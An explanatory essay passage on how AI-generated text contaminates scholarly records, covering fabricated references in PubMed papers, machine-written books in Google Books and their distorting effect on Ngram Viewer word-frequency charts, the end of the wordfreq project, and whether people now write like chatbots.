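Similarly, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added an invented reference to a commentary while polishing it. Topaz, who studies AI and knew about the risk, had checked the references but missed the invented one, which a journal editor caught. Topaz and colleagues then audited the open-access biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, and published the results in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026.

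Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that an audit found invented references in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The 2026 rate is about 0.36%, more than 400 times Crotty's corrected figure. The two rates measure different faults in different years, but the audit shows that a serious, checkable error reaches published biomedical papers far more often than pasted disclaimers did in 2024.

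Fake references remain rare. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* counts 4,046 among the 97.1 million references the team could verify, or about one in 24,000. After people checked the system's results, Topaz put its accuracy at 91%. This presumably means about 9% of the references it flagged were real, because a 9% error rate across all 97.1 million would have produced millions of false alarms. The audit may also have missed many fakes. According to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the letter, the team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, so it could not catch an invented paper that had none.

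*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a much higher number, conservatively estimating that authors cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025 alone. The study checked 111 million references in PubMed Central and three collections made up largely of preprints (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN). Its wider range of papers may explain part of the gap between the two studies, and the PubMed identifier requirement may explain more.

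Topaz said the audit did not establish what caused the increase, and mentioned paper mills and weak checks by journals as other possible factors. Yin's results make AI a more likely explanation, because fake references were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. People who were already making up references before 2023 would have had no reason to change their writing style to resemble ChatGPT's. The results don't prove that a chatbot invented any particular reference.

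A fake reference doesn't make a whole paper fraudulent, as Topaz's own near miss shows, but some cases are hard to explain as a single mistake. In a 2025 cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. Review articles, which summarize earlier research, had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. Doctors' treatment guidelines often rely on reviews, so errors in reviews can do more harm.

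Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor at The Lancet, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that its journals screen submissions for references that databases can't confirm, and will reject a paper over inappropriate invented references even after accepting it. Kleinert added that current tools cannot reliably spot the most convincing fakes, which often name real researchers and plausible dates. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, so a reader who found one through Google Scholar would have had no warning.

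## AI-written books in Google Books and the record of word use

Linguists and historians use the text of Google Books to study how language and culture have changed, so AI-written books there can mislead researchers as well as readers. Maiberg raised both problems in 404 Media's *Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*, published in early April 2024.

### The books and Google's reply

The apparently machine-written books Maiberg's phrase search found were on subjects other than AI. One was *Bears, Bulls, and Wolves: Stock Trading for the Twenty-Year-Old*, published in 2024 under the name Tristin McIver and presented as a comprehensive guide for beginners. 404 Media found that it covered the 2008 financial crisis and Facebook's stock market launch in a few short paragraphs, at about the depth of a Wikipedia summary.

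Another was the Twitter manual with the September 2021 disclaimer, *Maximize Your Twitter Presence* by Shu Chen Hou, which came out in March 2024. It has several pages of advice on getting a verified account, followed by the disclaimer that Twitter was still revising the process. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and let people pay for verification, so the advice was already useless when the book went on sale. Hou had published dozens of other books, mostly for children and with AI-generated pictures.

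Gary Price, a librarian who edits the news site infoDOCKET, told 404 Media that Google must know it is taking in AI-generated books and would be doing its users "a big favor by labeling it as such". Labels would also let researchers leave these books out of their counts. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, note that Amazon already requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content, though it doesn't pass this on to customers. But such labels depend on authors being honest, and the alternative, an AI detector, makes mistakes.

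Google replied that the books had appeared for "an uncommon, specific search query". It did not remove any of the books 404 Media had pointed out, and did not say whether it had a policy on AI-generated books or was working on one.

Google also said that none of the books had affected the Ngram Viewer, its word-frequency tool, but the Viewer's data ended in 2019 at the time, so a book published in 2024 could not have been in it. When 404 Media asked whether Google would filter such books out of future versions, Google said it was committed to keeping the Viewer "a high quality resource" and would "continue to evaluate our approach".

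Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, expected a feedback loop in which Google takes in AI-generated books and then trains new models on them. Hanna called the Viewer "already a pretty noisy signal" and predicted that it would "probably be completely unusable in a few years".

### How the Ngram Viewer counts words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "kindergarten" is a 1-gram and "child care" is a 2-gram. To chart "child care", the Viewer counts how often the phrase occurs in books published in a given year and divides by the total number of 2-grams in those books. Without this division, almost every phrase would seem to be getting more popular, because publishers now release many more books than they used to.

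According to Google's help page, the Viewer ignores n-grams found in fewer than 40 books. This threshold excludes many one-off oddities and could exclude a chatbot phrase that only a few books contain. It doesn't exclude ordinary words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", because thousands of human authors had already used them.

The counts don't reflect how many people read a book. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares the collection to a library that holds one copy of each title. A bestseller has no more weight than a book of the same length that nobody bought, unless reprints or new editions put it in the collection more than once.

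A prolific author can therefore have a large effect. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in Google's English fiction corpus "Lanny" is more frequent than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. With AI, an author can publish much faster than Sinclair did. PPC Land's *Amazon's self-help market drowns in AI-generated content* describes a study that found 74 books on Amazon under the name Noah Felix Bennett, all published between May and October 2025 and probably written with the help of AI.

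Pechenick and colleagues also found that scientific writing made up a growing part of the corpus during the twentieth century. In the 1960s, the capitalized "Figure", as used in academic papers, overtook "figure". Earlier researchers had noticed that books stopped mentioning any given year sooner than they once did, and suggested that society was forgetting the past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues argue that scientific papers, which mention years mainly in citations, are a more likely cause. Machine-written books could cause the same kind of error by changing the mix of texts in a way that looks like a change in people's habits.

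Scanning and dating errors also make the charts less reliable. Cook writes in *Ngram error rate* that the chart for "grok" rises before 1961, when the novelist Robert Heinlein invented the word, probably because Google dated some later books too early. A machine-written book could likewise be misdated to a year before chatbots existed, although it would take many such books to change a chart noticeably.

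These flaws rule the data out for some research. In *Frequency patterns of semantic change*, Feltgen, Fagard and Nadal (2017) followed about 400 French expressions over seven centuries, and chose a database with about 200 times fewer French texts than Google's. In Google's collection they found old English books in which the scanning software read "speak" as "steak", and about 30 versions of Corneille's play *Le Cid*, first published in 1637, with dates from 1775 to 2013. They still called Google's tool "formidable" for other purposes. Cook, too, thinks that very large effects in the charts probably point in the right direction. The question is whether AI-written books would add an error large enough to look like one of those effects.

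### What machine-written books would do to a chart

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose people use a certain word 5 times per million words, chatbots use it 50 times per million, and machines wrote 5% of all the words in a year's books. The chart would then show

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.25

uses per million. That is a rise of 45%, although no human author has changed how often they use the word.

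If *s* is the machine-written share of the text and chatbots use a word *k* times as often as people do, the word's frequency on the chart changes by a proportion of *s*(*k* − 1). With a 5% share, a word chatbots use ten times as often rises by 45%, while a word they never use falls by only 5%. The words chatbots favor would therefore stand out much more than the words they avoid.

AI-written books would hardly change the recorded frequency of many words. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot and human use of words that express obligation, such as "should" and "have to". Chatbots used them less than people now do in informal writing, but mostly at rates within the range found in books over the past century. A fair amount of machine-written text would make a study of "delve" unreliable, but a study of obligation words could still be reliable.

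The Viewer's smoothing would also make the cause harder to recognize. Smoothing replaces each year's value with an average of that year and its neighbors. At the usual setting of 3, the value for 2020 is the average of the seven years from 2017 to 2023, and near the end of the data the Viewer averages whatever years it has. Suppose the data ended in 2023 and the word in the example jumped from 5 to 7.25 that year:

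| Year | Uses per million | Chart with smoothing of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2020 | 5.00 | 5.32 |
| 2021 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| 2022 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| 2023 | 7.25 | 5.56 |

Smoothing turns the sudden jump into a gradual rise that begins in 2020, well before ChatGPT's release. Someone who saw only the smoothed line might reasonably attribute the rise to the pandemic.

### The data appear to end in 2022

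In July 2024, three months after Maiberg's story, Google added a new dataset to the Viewer that appears to end in 2022. According to the notes for *ngramr*, a program for downloading Ngram data, Google produced the current corpus in 2023, and Hart and colleagues used yearly figures from 1920 to 2022 in their August 2026 study. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so hardly any book in the data can contain its text. Hanna's forecast has not come true, but the data lack the later years needed to test it properly.

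Google may be holding those years back because of AI-generated text, or it may just be slow. Its help page mentions "quarterly" releases, but the earlier versions date from 2009, 2012 and 2020, so long gaps are not new. The page has no rule on AI-generated books, so if Google added 2023 to 2025, users would not know whether it had filtered out such books.

They might also have trouble finding out which data a published chart used. Each older corpus has a permanent identifier, such as googlebooks-eng-20200217 for the 2019 English corpus. The current ones have none, and Google says charts continue to change as it adds books and improves its scanning software. Two researchers who cite the current English corpus may have used different versions of it.

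Researchers can avoid most of these problems by ending their charts at 2022, even if Google adds later years, and setting smoothing to zero, as Hart and colleagues did. Unsmoothed lines are more jagged, but anyone who wants an average can download the figures and calculate one that leaves out the later years. The fixed 2019 corpus is safer for results that others need to reproduce. Google has removed it from the menu, but adding ":eng_2019" to a query still selects it. Researchers can also use it as a check, because if it differs from the current corpus for a year such as 1995, the cause must be a change in Google's collection or processing.

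These precautions don't help someone who wants to study English as people write it now. In July 2026 Ben Yagoda wrote to the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the Viewer "has problems with recent years" and asked about other tools. He didn't say what the problems were. His message, *Sketch Engine* (2026), mentions News on the Web, a collection of online news, but that is hardly a safe alternative if it includes rewriting sites like those Cox found in Google News.

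### How many new books contain AI text

If Google does add more years, the effect will depend on how many machine-written books it includes. Such books are now very common on Amazon. In *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (NBER, 2026), Reimers and Waldfogel report that the number of new e-books there rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. They ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles and found almost no AI text in books released through 2022. The detector flagged at least some AI text in 30% of books from 2023, 45% from 2024 and over 60% from 2025.

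Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found lower figures for 14,419 self-published novels from January 2023 to March 2026. They classed 20% as having substantial AI text, meaning the detector flagged more than a quarter of the book, and another 17.1% as having a little. None of the books disclosed it. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whole books, covered only fiction and left out titles with practically no sales, while Reimers and Waldfogel tested 1,000-word previews of e-books of all kinds. Both used detectors from the same company, Pangram. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cautions that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text, so the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

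The novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but 12.1% of sales. In a corpus that counts each title once, they would have the larger share, 20%, assuming they are about as long as the other novels.

The studies also report different effects on human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already active before chatbots have increased their output. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, in seven of eight genres, novels without AI text released in 2025 earned less per book than those released in 2023. These findings can both be true, since authors can publish more and earn less from each book. In the eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, earnings per book rose by 35%. AI text reached this genre later than the others and made up less of it. This supports the idea that AI books took sales from the others, but the comparison can't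 prove it because genres differ in many ways.

Much of the increase may never reach Google Books. Reimers and Waldfogel say it is largely confined to Amazon, because the number of new books with an ISBN, the standard number publishers use to identify a book, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. That may have changed in 2025, when self-published titles rose by 38.7% to more than 3.5 million, according to figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite from Bowker, the US agency for ISBNs. The two sets of figures must come from different counting methods, because Bowker's imply about 2.5 million self-published titles in 2024, more than the 2.37 million reported for all new books with an ISBN.

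The machine-written share of the Ngram data also depends on where Google gets its books. University libraries supplied most of the books for the first Ngram corpus, and they have little reason to buy a guide to Twitter written by a chatbot. But Google also takes files from publishers, which is probably how it got many of the books Maiberg found. If it includes those files in the Ngram data, the machine-written share could be far above the 5% in the example.

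Fiction would probably be especially vulnerable to AI-written books. Pechenick and colleagues recommended the 2012 version of Google's English fiction corpus because scientific writing had not distorted it much. That version is still safe, but a new fiction corpus that included many self-published novels would probably include AI-written text too.

Other research that treats Google Books as a record of human writing could also become less reliable. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Google Books to find rare expressions, which they defined as those in no more than five of its volumes and absent from a huge sample of the web. Such expressions made up 45% of the text of the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% for those without any. If Google indexes many AI-written novels that share a phrase, the phrase will no longer count as rare.

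### Why wordfreq stopped

One project that measured word use has already ended, partly because of AI. Robyn Speer's wordfreq was a free database of word frequencies in more than 40 languages, with data up to about 2021. In September 2024, 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* reported that Speer would stop updating the database. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote.

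404 Media's headline gave AI pollution as the reason wordfreq would no longer be updated, but Speer had several reasons. The note in Tesio's *Why wordfreq will not be updated* also says that X and Reddit had stopped offering their data freely, and that Speer did not want to do work that people might confuse with generative AI or that might benefit it. Speer's complaint about pollution concerned the web, not books. The book data in wordfreq came from Google's 2012 Ngram corpus, which is too old to contain chatbot text.

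The project still shows why combining sources may not solve the problem. Speer explains in *wordfreq* that the database ignored the highest and lowest figures for each word and averaged the rest. It had seven sources for English, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and Reddit. If only the web data had overstated "delve", this method would have discarded that figure. But it can't correct an error that affects several sources, and people now use chatbots to write nearly every kind of text that wordfreq collected.

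### Whether people now write like chatbots

Removing every machine-written book might still leave chatbot words behind, because people may have started using them. On the web, too, it is difficult to tell whether such words came from people or chatbots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, words that chatbots favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. An AI detector found signs of AI authorship on just over a third of such pages in July 2026.

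Those numbers are possible without any change in human writing. If people still used the words 12 times per 10,000 and chatbots wrote a third of the text, chatbots would need to use them about 54 times per 10,000 to bring the average to 26. That is 4.5 times the human rate, which is quite plausible. But the numbers would also fit if people had picked up some of the words and chatbots used them a little less. Most of the increase had happened by early 2024, while the share of pages with signs of AI authorship kept growing, so newer chatbots may use these words less than older ones.

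Speech is better evidence of changes in people's own word use, because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a conversation. Hart and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often had become more common in human speech since its release. Some speakers may read from scripts that a chatbot wrote, but the finding suggests that at least part of the increase comes from people changing how they talk.

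Anyone who wants a clean corpus must therefore decide what it should record. If the aim is to describe what published books contain, machine-written ones belong in it, and a rise in "delve" is accurate. Maiberg similarly wrote that the charts might come to show AI-generated content replacing human culture. If the aim is to study how people write, someone must decide whether to keep books like the 17.1% of novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found only a little AI text. Keeping them would let in some machine text, but leaving them out would lose a great deal of human writing. A detector could remove just the suspicious passages, but if it relies partly on vocabulary, it may also remove writing by people who have picked up chatbot words, and so hide a real change in the language.
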